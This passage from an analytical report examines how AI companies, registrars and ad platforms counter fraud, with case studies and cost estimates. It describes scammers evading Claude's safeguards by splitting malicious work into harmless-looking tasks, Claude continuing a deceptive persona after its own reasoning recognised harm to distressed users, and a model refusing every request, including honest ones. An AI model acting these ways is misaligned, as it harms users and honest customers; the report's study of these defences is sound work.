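*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the open-model research group EleutherAI, argues that refusal training could only plausibly work where users reach a model through a service that its developer monitors. For open-weight models, it proposes filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Filtering is unlikely to help much against fraud, because scammers mainly need friendly letters and fluent translation, and a model that couldn't produce those would be of little use to anyone.

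Refusals can still reduce a scammer's profit when the scammer needs a new piece of text for each victim. The 2024 phishing trial put the cost of an individually written AI email at about 12 cents and its revenue at about $1.70. If a model refused nine attempts in ten at random, the scammer would need ten attempts on average for each email. The cost would rise to at most $1.20, and the profit would fall from $1.58 to about 50 cents. But if the scammer sent one successful email to 1,000 people, the nine failed attempts would add about a tenth of a cent per recipient. Real refusals are less random, and repeated attempts may lead the AI company to ban the account. Still, the calculation suggests that refusals are more effective against long personal conversations than against mass emails, provided that the model can recognize the conversations as fraud.

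All these tests measured text, but fraud probably depends on AI most for fake videos, so refusals might achieve more there. Hughes and colleagues found a seller who charged $1 in 2023 for an AI-made nude image of a real person. They see such services as a sign that refusals had made these images hard for ordinary users to produce, and suggest tracking prices over time to measure how well some safeguards work. Researchers could do the same for fake celebrity endorsements. A rising price would be better evidence than a high refusal rate, because it would reflect what scammers can get from every available model, including open-weight ones.

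### Refusing honest users

Researchers such as Heiding and Lermen need realistic phishing emails, and so do companies that run drills for their staff. A model usually can't check whether someone who claims to run security training really does. Other people only want to learn about scams. In the *GuardPhish* data, many of the harmless requests that models labeled as phishing came from this group, including one about how to spot web addresses that imitate a well-known shop.

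Even a modest error rate can affect many honest users if scammers are rare. If 100 of 10,000 requests that mention phishing came from scammers, a model that refused everything it labeled as phishing would, with Gemma's error rates, stop 99 scammers and turn away about 535 honest users. With Llama's error rates, it would also stop 99 scammers but turn away about 2,570 honest users. These figures are illustrative and probably overstate the problem for ordinary marketing, because most marketing emails don't mention phishing and Mishra and colleagues told the models to choose "phishing" when unsure.

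How often current models refuse honest users is an open question. Heiding and Lermen, Mai and colleagues, and Squire tested only fraudulent tasks, so a model that refused every request would have earned a perfect score. Grok 4.7 refused every time in Squire's simulation, and the same caution might well lead it to refuse to help an honest person who charges for delivering free furniture.

Claude Opus 5.5 avoided much of this trade-off. It refused or warned the buyer in only seven of its 120 conversations, but in 88 of the others it agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery. An honest seller loses little this way and a scammer gets nothing, so the model doesn't have to work out which of the two it is serving. Squire points out that a count of refusals would have missed this. The approach departs from the user's instructions, and it works because a sale has a point at which the buyer can check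 the goods, which a phishing email does not. For a company that wants to run phishing drills, the more practical answer is probably for the AI company to check who the customer is.

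## What AI companies can do outside the model

An AI company has more information about a customer than its model gets from one conversation. It can check the account's history, payment card, and internet connection, and look for other accounts that use the same card or connection. This can expose a scammer whose individual requests all look innocent.

A company can combine evidence from across an account's activity, which can justify a ban even when none of the account's requests would have justified a refusal. For example, suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a scammer. If an account translates affectionate messages to strangers, which scammers' accounts do five times as often as other people's, the chance that it belongs to a scammer rises to 0.5%. If it also makes an image of a stock-purchase confirmation, which is 20 times as common among scammers, the chance rises to 9%. If it also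 shares a payment card with an account that the company banned for fraud, and that is 50 times as common among scammers, the chance reaches 83%. These ratios are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the signs are independent.

### Detecting an operation across conversations

An investigation can begin with a tip, like the one from WhatsApp that led OpenAI to the Cambodian network. Investigators then look for related accounts and read their conversations together. Some users in that network posed as romantic partners or as police officers demanding fines, while others recorded workers' debts and disciplinary fines or made advertisements for "chatter" jobs that came with flights and meals. Reading the conversations together helps because an ordinary request, such as translating a staff notice, can look suspicious when related accounts are forging passports.

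Scammers may even reveal their internal records to an AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Date Bait", a fake dating agency that advertised to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where a "mentor" pressed them to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports that assigned each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. These reports and admissions were much stronger evidence than the receptionist's greetings alone.

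*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the clearest example of missing context. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, though about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas powered by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. Users bought coins to keep talking. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary roleplay app, and Anthropic concluded that neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any exchange.

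Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation that Anthropic sampled. Wider evidence showed what the studio was doing. Its developer documents described a feature that changed the apps' appearance during app store review, and its software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Missing context doesn't excuse every reply, because in a few conversations, some with people who had disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude's own reasoning identified the harm and Claude continued anyway.

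Scammers can also split a suspicious task into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic found an Iranian user using free accounts to build malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into small web-development tasks across several sessions. A reviewer who can see all the sessions can reconstruct the overall task.

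No AI company can see all fraud activity, so sharing findings matters. The dating studio used other companies' models to edit profile pictures and suggest replies for its human workers. Anthropic shared its findings with other AI companies and gave Apple and Google details that could help them find the apps in their stores. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both activity on Gemini, Google's AI model, and investigations of break-ins at other organizations. Together, these sources can show what attackers did after they left the chatbot, although these reports mainly cover cyberattacks.

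Scam operations could exploit privacy arrangements and resellers, both of which limit what an AI company can detect. Some business services promise "zero data retention", meaning that the AI company doesn't keep the conversations. Anthropic describes a platform for biology researchers that used such a service to hide what its users were asking. With a reseller, one account may carry requests from many unrelated people.

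### The Outsider case, from detection to outcome

Google's action against the phishing service Outsider is easier to trace than most cases because a security firm counted the service's pages before and afterward. Outsider supplied fake websites to people who lacked the skill to build their own. It operated through Telegram and offered nearly 300 templates, according to Google's legal filing, which Schneier quotes in *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini*. It also gave customers instructions for using Gemini to imitate sites such as YouTube and New York's toll service.

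Much of the evidence came from outside Gemini. A request for a toll-payment page might come from a web designer, but the Telegram instructions made the purpose clear. Brittain reported in *Google targets AI-powered phishing in New York lawsuit* that Google also detected more than 1.5 million web addresses linked to Outsider between November 2025 and April 2026.

Google sued Outsider, a suspected scam network, on June 12, 2026. It was the company's first legal action over the alleged use of Gemini to scam American consumers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network*. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* describes work with the FBI, and with AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon to block the group's texts. Later that month, a federal judge barred Outsider's members from using Gemini and other AI tools for the scams (Law360's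 *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*). Schneier supported the lawsuit but was unsure it would have any effect.

The security firm Group-IB found more than 100,000 Outsider phishing pages between December 2025 and May 2026. It found more than 700 new ones within a month of the takedown, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (2026). The earlier count averages nearly 17,000 pages a month, so the rate fell by about 96% if Group-IB counted the same way both times.

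That would be a large gross reduction, though the later count may have missed pages that the operators had learned to hide. It's also unclear how much of the reduction came from controls on Gemini, since the FBI and the phone companies acted at about the same time. Outsider's customers could also have switched to another service, as some customers of Lighthouse, another phishing kit, may have done earlier. Google sued Lighthouse's makers in November 2025 and said within days that the kit had shut down, as SecurityWeek's *Google Says Chinese 'Lighthouse' Phishing Kit Disrupted Following Lawsuit* reported. Google's count of Outsider addresses starts that same month, but the timing alone can't establish that Lighthouse customers moved to Outsider.

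### What happens after a ban

None of the OpenAI and Anthropic fraud cases described here includes an estimate of how many victims the bans spared or how many banned operators returned. OpenAI's figures for Date Bait suggest hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but they come from the scammers' own messages and OpenAI could not verify them. OpenAI also thinks targeted ads were a key reason people engaged with the scam. Banning the ChatGPT accounts would not have removed those ads.

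The number of banned accounts doesn't show how many operators were stopped, because one operator can hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, for all kinds of violations (Anthropic, 2026). In its September report, Anthropic attributes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to Alibaba, which it accuses of copying the model's abilities by training on Claude's answers. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one.

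Other examples of banned operators returning also come from outside fraud. The biology platform regained access within days of a ban, and within weeks its developer was working from new accounts under new identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian propaganda operation that returned and appeared to be using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. Most scammers have less money than Alibaba, so they may find it harder to return than these cases suggest. AI companies could track and publish how many banned fraud operations they detect again within, say, 90 days, though that figure would miss operations that had moved to a competitor or an open-weight model.

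### Checking who the customer is

An AI company can make it harder for banned users to return by checking customers' identities. Asking only for an email address and a payment card provides little protection. Anthropic found resellers opening thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. For a stricter check, a company might ask for an official document and a live picture of the customer's face.

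The value of such a check depends on how quickly the company detects fraud afterward. Suppose a verified AI account costs a scammer $85, about what scam compounds paid for the identities behind a set of dating profiles. The check adds 8.5 cents to the cost of each conversation if the company bans the account after 1,000 conversations, and $8.50 if it bans the account after ten. AI conversations in Squire's simulation cost about 2.5 cents each, so either increase would matter to a mass operation, but probably only the larger one would matter to a scam that takes thousands of dollars from each victim.

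A compound could also make its workers pass the checks with their own faces and documents. Identity checks also don't prevent the use of stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use an AI model at a customer's expense. Security Affairs' *Google*, a summary of Google's threat research, describes a black market in these keys. It also describes Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private AI for crime but ran on commercial and open-source tools. AI companies can therefore disable parts of some "criminal" chatbots by cutting off the accounts or keys behind them.

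Strict checks burden honest users, who must hand over identity documents to get help with a letter. Such checks make more sense for riskier services, such as phishing drills, voice cloning or realistic video of real people. Anthropic makes a similar argument about advanced biology, where it wants to limit the most sensitive abilities to trusted users.

### Consent for voice cloning

Voice-cloning software needs a recording of the person it will imitate. The weakest consent check is a box that customers tick to say they have the right to use the voice. A stronger check requires the speaker to read aloud a sentence the company has just chosen, and compares that recording with the voice in the sample. Someone who has only a clip from a podcast or a voicemail greeting would fail this check.

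Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025. With ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, its researchers could clone a voice from publicly available audio after little more than ticking a box. Descript and Resemble AI made this harder. These companies may have tightened their checks since, but at the time a scammer could easily have chosen a product with weaker checks. A strict check at one company may therefore protect its reputation more than potential victims, unless most of its competitors adopt one too. Even then, scammers could avoid the checks by running a voice model on their own computers.

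Controls on a language model are a poor substitute for consent checks by companies that make voice-cloning software. Anthropic found someone using Claude's custom-skills feature to clone the voices of three Iranian writers for propaganda. Claude writes text, so other software presumably produced the audio, and the company behind that software was better placed to ask whether the writers had agreed.

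### Marking AI-made media

AI companies can mark the images, video and sound that their systems produce. One method attaches a signed record to the file, stating which tool made it. The signature reveals tampering with the record, but anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format, and some websites strip it automatically. Another method adds a watermark, a pattern in the picture or sound itself that only a detector can find. Watermarks survive more kinds of copying, though heavy editing can damage them, and a detector usually recognizes only the marks it was built for.

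Ruth would probably never check the presenter's video for a mark, but the advertising platform could do so automatically before running the ad, and flag it for human review if it showed an AI-made celebrity recommending an investment. The mark works only if the platform reads it. When the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a signed record to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real.

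The signed record doesn't help with a cloned voice on the phone, because the call carries only the sound. People may also come to treat unmarked media as genuine, even though scammers can use open-weight software that never adds a mark. Marks are therefore more useful for catching careless scammers than for assuring people that media is genuine.

### AI products that host fraud

An AI company usually loses control of its model's output once the user copies it elsewhere, but it has more control when it also publishes the output. Some web hosts now offer AI site builders, which turn a written description into a working website and can put it online at the host's own address. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) gives the example of Vercel's v0, which phishers use to make near-identical copies of brands' pages with working login forms. Businesses' security systems tend to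 trust the host's address, so they tend to trust the fake page too. Free web hosting had this problem before AI, but the builder removes most of the work of making the copy.

A company that both builds and hosts a website has far more opportunities to stop fraud than one that only supplies the code. It can see both the request and the finished page, and compare the page with the real site it may be imitating. It can let a designer build a bank login page privately but require proof of permission before putting it online. If it publishes a fraudulent page by mistake, it can take the page down after the first complaint and protect later visitors, which it couldn't do if it had only supplied the code.

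Removal can be slow. Strutt and Piscitello note that many of these services are for developers, and that providers have difficulty finding disguised malicious code on them quickly. Scammers may also export the code and host it elsewhere, which leaves the AI company in control of only the account and the model.

Security Affairs describes "ClickFix" scams that use pages hosted on AI services to trick people into installing malware. The AI company can delete such a page, as any web host can, even if its model did not refuse to write it.

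### Assistants that recommend fake shops

Futurism reported that an ordinary shopping request, for "popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags," led ChatGPT to recommend the fake shops mentioned earlier. The original business stopped trading after administrators took over on January 21, 2026, and the retailer Next bought the brand. With the official website gone, copies faced less competition for customers still looking for it.

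Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* reported that Anna Jones of Ask Silver, the service that found the links, thought scammers might have "poisoned" the information that ChatGPT draws on by publishing cloned pages. This was not established, and the assistant may simply have found pages that matched the question without detecting that the real shop had closed.

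A Tom's Guide reporter lost money in a similar way after using ChatGPT to shop and ordering a swimsuit from a site that copied a popular brand. OpenAI responded that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in shopping results and had acted on the ones it identified. We can't tell from these two cases how often this happens, but many people could be exposed to it. AARP, an American organization for older people, cites a Norton survey in which 38% of Americans planned to use AI tools for gift ideas.

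When an assistant recommends shops, the company behind it has much of the power of an advertising network. It decides which links reach which customers, can remove a bad link from everyone's results, and can check a site before showing it. An "official" Russell & Bromley shop at a web address registered after January 2026 should have looked suspicious, and Next's own website would have been a safer recommendation.

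OpenAI may know less about a seller than an advertising network does, because a fake shop can appear in unpaid results without the account and payment card that an advertiser has. With no account to ban, OpenAI can only stop recommending the site, and the scammer can then copy the shop to a new address. Checking sites before recommending them is therefore likely to work better than removing them after a complaint.

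### Asking a chatbot about a suspected scam

The same assistants also help people recognize fraud. If Ruth pasted the account manager's messages into a chatbot and mentioned the $6,000 payment, the chatbot would have much of the context that a model lacks when the scammer asks it to polish a single note, including that a stranger had contacted her and wanted money. It could advise her before she paid.

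According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI has said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, citing millions of scam checks a month. The number of checks suggests demand, but the ratio is weak evidence that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists. OpenAI can count only the scam use it detects. A scammer may also use one conversation to prepare messages for hundreds of people, while many people who check a message may already have decided not to pay. The ratio also doesn't show how often ChatGPT's advice was right.

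A useful test would give chatbots a mix of real scam messages and genuine ones from banks, shops and delivery companies, and measure how often they miss a scam and how often they flag a genuine message. Someone wrongly told that a scam is safe could lose their savings, particularly if they had been hesitating. A false alarm might stop someone from paying a real bill, and it can also harm an honest business. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes a preliminary decision by a German court against Google, whose AI search summaries had wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams. The court held Google liable and barred it from spreading the false claims.

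A chatbot can reduce both risks by helping the user check a specific fact instead of guessing whether a company is honest. For Ruth, it could explain how to look up Alder Trade on the financial regulator's register, and tell her to use the contact details listed there instead of those in the account manager's messages.

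## Domain names and web hosting

To buy a domain, a customer chooses a name on a registrar's website, enters contact details and pays. The first year often costs less than $2. The registrar passes the order to the registry, which adds the name to the list computers use to find sites with that ending. ICANN, the non-profit that oversees generic endings such as .com and .top, gives registrars up to 15 days to verify the buyer's contact details. Country endings such as .cn have their own rules.

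A registrar or registry suspends a domain by placing a hold on it, which removes the name from the domain name system (DNS). The page may still exist on the host's computers, but the link no longer leads to it. Suspension protects everyone, whereas a blocklist protects only people whose browser, email service or network uses it.

Suspension comes after the scam has started, and scammers don't need much time. The DNS Research Federation's *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* (2025) cites research that puts the average life of a malicious domain at four to six hours. If Alder Trade loses one of its forty similar domain names, it can switch to the next. A check at the point of sale can stop the scam before anyone sees it, but the registrar has to judge the buyer before there is a website to look at, and honest buyers face the same check.

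### What attracts criminals to a registrar

*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński et al., 2025), a study funded by ICANN, compared about 14,500 domains that criminals had registered for phishing with about 15,400 harmless ones. The phishing domains appeared on blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. The researchers recorded 73 features of the registrars and domain endings, such as prices, payment methods and identity checks. They also tried to add names like facebook-login-page to registrars' shopping carts. Two registrars blocked such names. Another automatically suggested facebook-login-page.company and described it as suitable for an official Facebook login page.

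The main analysis combined many of these features into 14 factors. For each pairing of a registrar with an ending, it estimated how the number of malicious domains varied with each factor while holding the others constant:

expected malicious domains = baseline × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here each x is a factor and each b is its estimated coefficient. The coefficient for a dollar of discount was 0.40, and e^0.40 is about 1.49, so each dollar of discount was associated with 49% more malicious domains.

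| Factor | Difference in malicious domains |
|---|---|
| Software access (an API) for registering domains or creating accounts automatically | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | +30% |
| Each dollar off the registration price | +6.6% |
| Strict restrictions on who can register | −63% |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% |
| Bank transfers accepted | −74% |
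| Free security certificates | −81% |

The 49% applies to promotional discounts, although some accounts quote it for any price cut. A lower price without a promotion had a much weaker association.

The last two rows show why these figures are not estimates of cause and effect. A free certificate helps a fake site look secure, so any effect it has should be to attract criminals. Accepting bank transfers shouldn't deter a criminal who can pay by card. Registrars that offer these options probably differ from other registrars in ways the model did not include. The 14 factors also exclude the number of domains a registrar sells, so a large registrar with an API might have more malicious domains simply because it has more customers.

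A second model partly addresses this by comparing malicious domains with harmless ones, and its associations are far smaller. Each dollar of discount was associated with 1.3% higher odds that a domain was malicious, and restrictions with 19% lower odds. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) cautions that the 401% figure is a correlation. Cheap, automated registration plausibly attracts criminals, but a registrar that closed its API should not expect to lose four-fifths of its malicious domains.

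Nosyk and colleagues found almost no association between how quickly registrars suspended domains and how many malicious domains they had. They suggest that even a short-lived phishing page can collect enough passwords to be worthwhile. But they included only domains suspended within a month, which leaves out many of the malicious domains at registrars that ignore complaints, so we can't tell from the study whether criminals prefer those registrars. Even if fast suspension doesn't affect which registrars criminals choose, it still protects people who would have clicked later.

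### China's rules for .cn

For much of 2007 and 2008, .cn domains cost one yuan (about 15 US cents) each, and spammers bought many to use briefly and discard. From December 14, 2009, the registry required paper documents and restricted purchases by individuals and through foreign registrars. The lowest reported price also rose to about $10.

Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, tracked the domains that appeared in spam before and after the change. The study long predates generative AI and covers all kinds of spam, not just fraud. Spammers almost completely stopped registering .cn names within days, but kept using their existing ones for another six weeks, probably because they had a stockpile. By mid-January they were registering Russian .ru names at about the rate they had previously registered .cn names, and the total volume of spam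 had not changed.

New .cn spam domains therefore fell by close to 100%, but spammers moved elsewhere, so the net reduction was about zero. The price and the paperwork changed together, so we can't tell which of them made spammers leave.

Identity checks did not keep .cn free of phishing. *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024), a report by Interisle, a consultancy that tracks cybercrime, counted 55,627 .cn domains used for phishing in the year to April 2024, or about 68 for every 10,000 registered. ICANN contrasts .cn with Denmark's .dk, which also checks identities but has little abuse, and concludes that the quality of the checks matters.

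A comparison of country domain endings in the European Union gives some support to identity rules. Criminals had registered 5.2 phishing domains per 10,000 under endings open to anyone, 1.5 under those that verified identity, and 0.9 under those that required a local presence. But the rate for the 25 most abused new generic endings was 262 per 10,000. Identity rules can't explain most of that gap, because even the European endings without them had very little phishing. Price and the choice of registrars may matter more.

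Liu and colleagues also studied the suspension of existing domains by eNom, a large registrar that agreed in September 2010 to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that vets online pharmacies. Of 1,223 eNom domains that spammers had used to advertise pharmacies, eNom suspended 825, and the owners moved 151 to other registrars. Unlike the .cn rules, the suspensions took away domains that spammers had already paid for and advertised. But eNom had sold only 9% of the pharmacy domains in the sample, and spammers could register replacements elsewhere.

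### The closure of Freenom

Freenom ran five country-code domains, including .tk and .ml, and gave away names under them. According to Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2023* (2023), its domains were used in 14% of all phishing attacks in past years. Freenom stopped accepting registrations in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so most of the abuse of its domains predates generative AI.

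| | May 2022–April 2023 | May 2023–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing attacks | 1,850,392 | 1,897,952 |
| Domains used for phishing | 1,124,679 | 1,117,670 |
| Domains registered by criminals for phishing | 725,520 | 878,111 |
| Share of phishing domains under new generic endings | 25% | 42% |
| Attacks using subdomain providers | 302,086 | 454,948 |

New generic endings are those introduced since 2014, such as .top and .shop. A subdomain provider gives customers an address under a domain it owns, usually for free, as Google does with blogspot.com.

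The total number of phishing domains barely changed, which suggests that phishers replaced almost all the domains they had lost. Some of them now had to pay, but not much. All the phishing domains that criminals registered worldwide in the second year would have cost about $4.1 million in total at $4.71 each, the average price of the phishing domains in INFERMAL.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The first year includes more than three months after Freenom stopped registrations, and we don't know how much phishing would have grown if Freenom had continued them. Attacks rose by only 3%, the smallest increase since Interisle began counting in 2020, so the closure may have slowed growth for a while. Some of the 51% rise in subdomain abuse may also have been unrelated to Freenom. A single campaign imitating the Russian gas company Gazprom used at least 44,461 addresses on Google's Blogger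 service, equal to 29% of the increase.

Any slowdown was brief. The next year, the number of domains used for phishing rose 38% to more than 1.5 million, the highest Interisle had recorded.

### Domains sold to criminals in 2025

Buyers registered 85 million domains under generic top-level domains in 2025. Interisle (2026) found that 8.5 million of them, or 10%, were on security companies' blocklists by May 18, 2026. These lists cover malware and spam as well as fraud, and the figures don't show whether AI helped to make the sites. A contributor to an ICANN mailing list, karl (2026), objected that a blocklist entry is hearsay, not proof of what someone did with the domain. But email services and browsers rely on these lists, and blocklists also miss many bad domains. Only 56.6% of the 332,000 scam-related domains on one FBI list ever appeared on the blocklists Interisle monitors.

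Interisle estimates that the true share could be 20%. It expects blocklists to reach 10.1 million of the 2025 domains by the end of 2026. It then raises that number by two-thirds, because an ICANN study of domains registered in batches found about two unlisted domains for every three listed ones. The 20% estimate is less certain than the 10% figure because the two adjustments may overlap, since some of the unlisted domains in a batch will probably be listed later.

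Abuse varies enormously between registrars, and the five with the most blocklisted domains accounted for half of the total.

| Registrar | Domains registered in 2025 | Share blocklisted |
|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy | 12.4 million | 4.7% |
| Namecheap | 10.2 million | 8.0% |
| Dynadot | 4.9 million | 21.0% |
| Gname | 2.5 million | 40.2% |
| NiceNIC | 0.18 million | 87.6% |

A domain ending can grow fast without this much abuse. The .xyz ending almost doubled in size in 2025, but only 3.8% of its new domains were blocklisted.

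FUNNULL, a company that supplied web infrastructure to investment scams like Alder Trade, was one of the largest criminal buyers of domains. US victims reported losing an average of more than $150,000 each to sites linked to the company, so a higher domain price would make little difference to such scams. FUNNULL's purchases helped the .loan ending grow from 7,000 domains in January 2024 to 132,000 in September 2025. Most of the new names were just numbers, such as 27272.loan.

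Of those 132,000 domains, blocklists flagged 76,892 during 2025 and 2026. Interisle looked for others that were registered through the same registrars within minutes of the flagged ones, used the same hosting and followed the same naming pattern. It found almost 32,000 more, none of which the registrars or registry had suspended. They had removed only 7% of the blocklisted domains within a year of registration. The United States imposed sanctions on FUNNULL in May 2025, but it later bought thousands more .loan domains, including large sets from American registrars.

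### ICANN's 2024 rules

Since April 5, 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registries to act promptly when they have "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain for phishing, malware or a few related kinds of abuse. The duty covers only generic top-level domains, such as .com. It may not cover Alder Trade's website, because a fake investment platform doesn't necessarily imitate another company or spread malware. Registrars have a separate duty to investigate reports of other illegal activity.

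DNSRF measured how often registrars and registries disabled domains reported for phishing or malware. Between September 2024 and March 2025, the share disabled within 24 hours rose from 11% to 22%, and the share disabled within a week rose from 18% to 48%. Disabling a domain took eight days on average, compared with about an hour in INFERMAL, though the two studies selected their domains differently.

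The improvement is encouraging but weak evidence that the rules worked. The measurements began five months after the rules took effect, so there is no baseline from before the rules, and DNSRF says it is too early to credit them. The low 24-hour rate also doesn't prove that most registrars broke their contracts, which require "prompt" action against phishing but set no 24-hour limit. Some of the reports probably concerned hacked sites that a registrar should not suspend.

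In its first two years of enforcing rules on DNS abuse, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations, resolved more than 480, and contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains. These figures come from *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), a summary by NiceNIC, the registrar with the highest blocklisted share in the table above. The 25,000 domains equal about 0.3% of the blocklisted domains registered in 2025 alone. This comparison somewhat understates the rules' effect, because registrars suspend many domains without ICANN's involvement, and an investigation may change how a registrar handles later complaints.

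The penalties have been mild. By December 2025, ICANN had issued four formal breach notices under the new rules (*Contractual Compliance Update*, 2026). In January 2026 it issued a fifth notice, under its rules for other kinds of abuse, for failure to investigate reports about nearly 20,000 domains allegedly used for investment and cryptocurrency fraud. ICANN's monthly figures (2026) show no suspension or termination notices under the new rules between June 2025 and May 2026. A registrar that profits from criminal customers therefore has little reason to fear losing its right to sell domains.

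ICANN has cited the .top ending to illustrate what the new rules allow, since the contract for .top had not previously required action against this abuse. Discouragingly, blocklists still flagged 1.8 million of the .top domains registered in 2025, or 35%. Only .com, which is far larger, had more flagged domains.

Phishing overall has not fallen either. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counted 425,808 attacks in June 2026, the highest monthly total since April 2023 (APWG 2026). The total might have been higher without the rules.

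ICANN is considering whether to require registrars to check associated domains. A registrar with evidence that a customer was using one domain for abuse would have to investigate the customer's other domains. In August 2026, ICANN's policy body for generic top-level domains published eight preliminary recommendations on this (GNSO (2026)) and opened a 40-day public comment period.

Such checks would help with Alder Trade's forty names if one registrar had sold them all. They would work less well against FUNNULL, which split consecutively numbered names among several registrars. In one case, it registered 00044.pink through 00099.pink on a single day through three registrars. Only the registry could see the whole sequence, so registries may be better placed to do some of these checks.

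ICANN has postponed work on a second proposal, which would restrict new customers' access to APIs. According to *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, governments want enforceable rules on both proposals before ICANN introduces more generic domain endings. Leaving the API limits until later is unfortunate if the INFERMAL results are even roughly right, because those limits could prevent criminals from buying domains in bulk, while checks on associated domains begin only after a criminal has started using one.

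### Hacked sites and free hosting

Criminals sometimes use a domain that someone else registered. For example, they may break into a bakery's website and add a fake bank login page. Suspending the bakery's domain would take down the fake page, but also the bakery's real website and email. It is better for the hosting company to delete the page and for the owner to fix the security hole.

In the year to April 2024, about 21% of the domains used for phishing belonged to other people whose sites had been hacked. The share was 7% under new generic endings such as .top and 48% under country endings. A registrar that suspended every reported domain would therefore do little harm under .top but could close many legitimate sites under a country ending. The ISPCP, which represents internet providers within ICANN, wants a meaningful standard of evidence before a registrar has to investigate a customer's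 other domains, partly to protect owners of hacked sites.

Free hosting poses a different problem because only the hosting provider can remove a single site. If a scammer puts Alder Trade's page at aldertrade.pages.dev, no registrar has sold that name, and suspending pages.dev would take down every other site under it. Cloudflare, which runs pages.dev, would have to remove the address.

Subdomain providers hosted 24% of phishing attacks in the year to April 2024, and more than half of those used Google's services. The number of attacks hosted by subdomain providers fell the following year, largely because phishers used Blogger less. It then rose in the 2026 study as phishers turned to other providers, some of which also offer AI site builders (Strutt and Piscitello). Some of the phishing that left Google probably moved to these providers, so the net reduction was probably smaller than the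 decline at Google.

ICANN has no specific rules for subdomain abuse. One proposal would use registrars' and registries' terms of service to set duties for customers who offer subdomains, but ICANN has not made it a priority. Ten companies accounted for 90% of the attacks hosted on subdomain providers' services in 2023–24, so voluntary action by a few large companies could address most of the current abuse. As with Freenom, though, phishers would probably look for smaller providers with weaker checks.

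### The cost to honest buyers

Checks on domain buyers are easier to justify than refusals by AI models because a much larger share of domain registrations than of AI requests is malicious. If 10% of registrations are malicious, a check that stops them is worthwhile when the loss it prevents per malicious registration is at least nine times the burden on each honest buyer. The threshold was 999 times in the earlier example of the deadline email. It is about 20 times at GoDaddy, where 4.7% of registrations are malicious, and about one seventh at NiceNIC, where 87.6% are.

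This calculation treats each domain as a separate buyer, which makes universal checks look better than they are. Criminals buy in bulk, so they make up a smaller share of customers than of domains. Interisle estimates that 88% of the blocklisted domains came from purchases of at least ten, with no more than ten minutes between one domain and the next. A check that started at the tenth domain would spare most people who want a single website, but it would still affect honest bulk buyers such as web agencies and companies protecting their brands. It is unclear how many honest bulk buyers there are, because Interisle counted only bulk purchases of blocklisted domains.

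Some registrars already limit automated purchases. GoDaddy, for example, began requiring customers to have at least 50 domains before they could use its tool for checking which names are available. Nosyk and colleagues did not measure whether this requirement reduced abuse. It also shuts out small, honest developers.

People who publish criticism of a government may have good reasons not to give a registrar their identity documents, and criminals can pass an identity check with stolen ones. As with AI accounts, a stolen identity costs little per use if it works for thousands of purchases, so the check is much more useful when the registrar also limits what a new customer can do.

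Registrars will also suspend some domains by mistake, and a small business can lose its website and email while it appeals. The group drafting ICANN's rules on associated domains has suggested that existing procedures give these owners some protection, but as of May 2026 it had not assessed how the new checks would affect them.

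## Advertising networks

Alder Trade needs people to visit its website, and ads are one of the quickest ways to bring them in. An advertising platform is better placed than a registrar to spot the scam because it can see the fake video as well as the link. It also chooses who sees them. But it loses ad revenue when it blocks a scammer.

The most detailed evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reviewed internal documents from about 2021 to 2025, and the Pulitzer Prizes website reprints their stories. Meta says the documents give a selective picture. The documents' figures cover all scam ads, whether or not the scammers used AI.

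### How an ad reaches a feed

An advertiser opens an account, uploads a picture or video with some text and a link, chooses which countries to target, and sets a budget. For most ads, Meta has asked for little more than an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. Automated systems then review the ad, sometimes within minutes.

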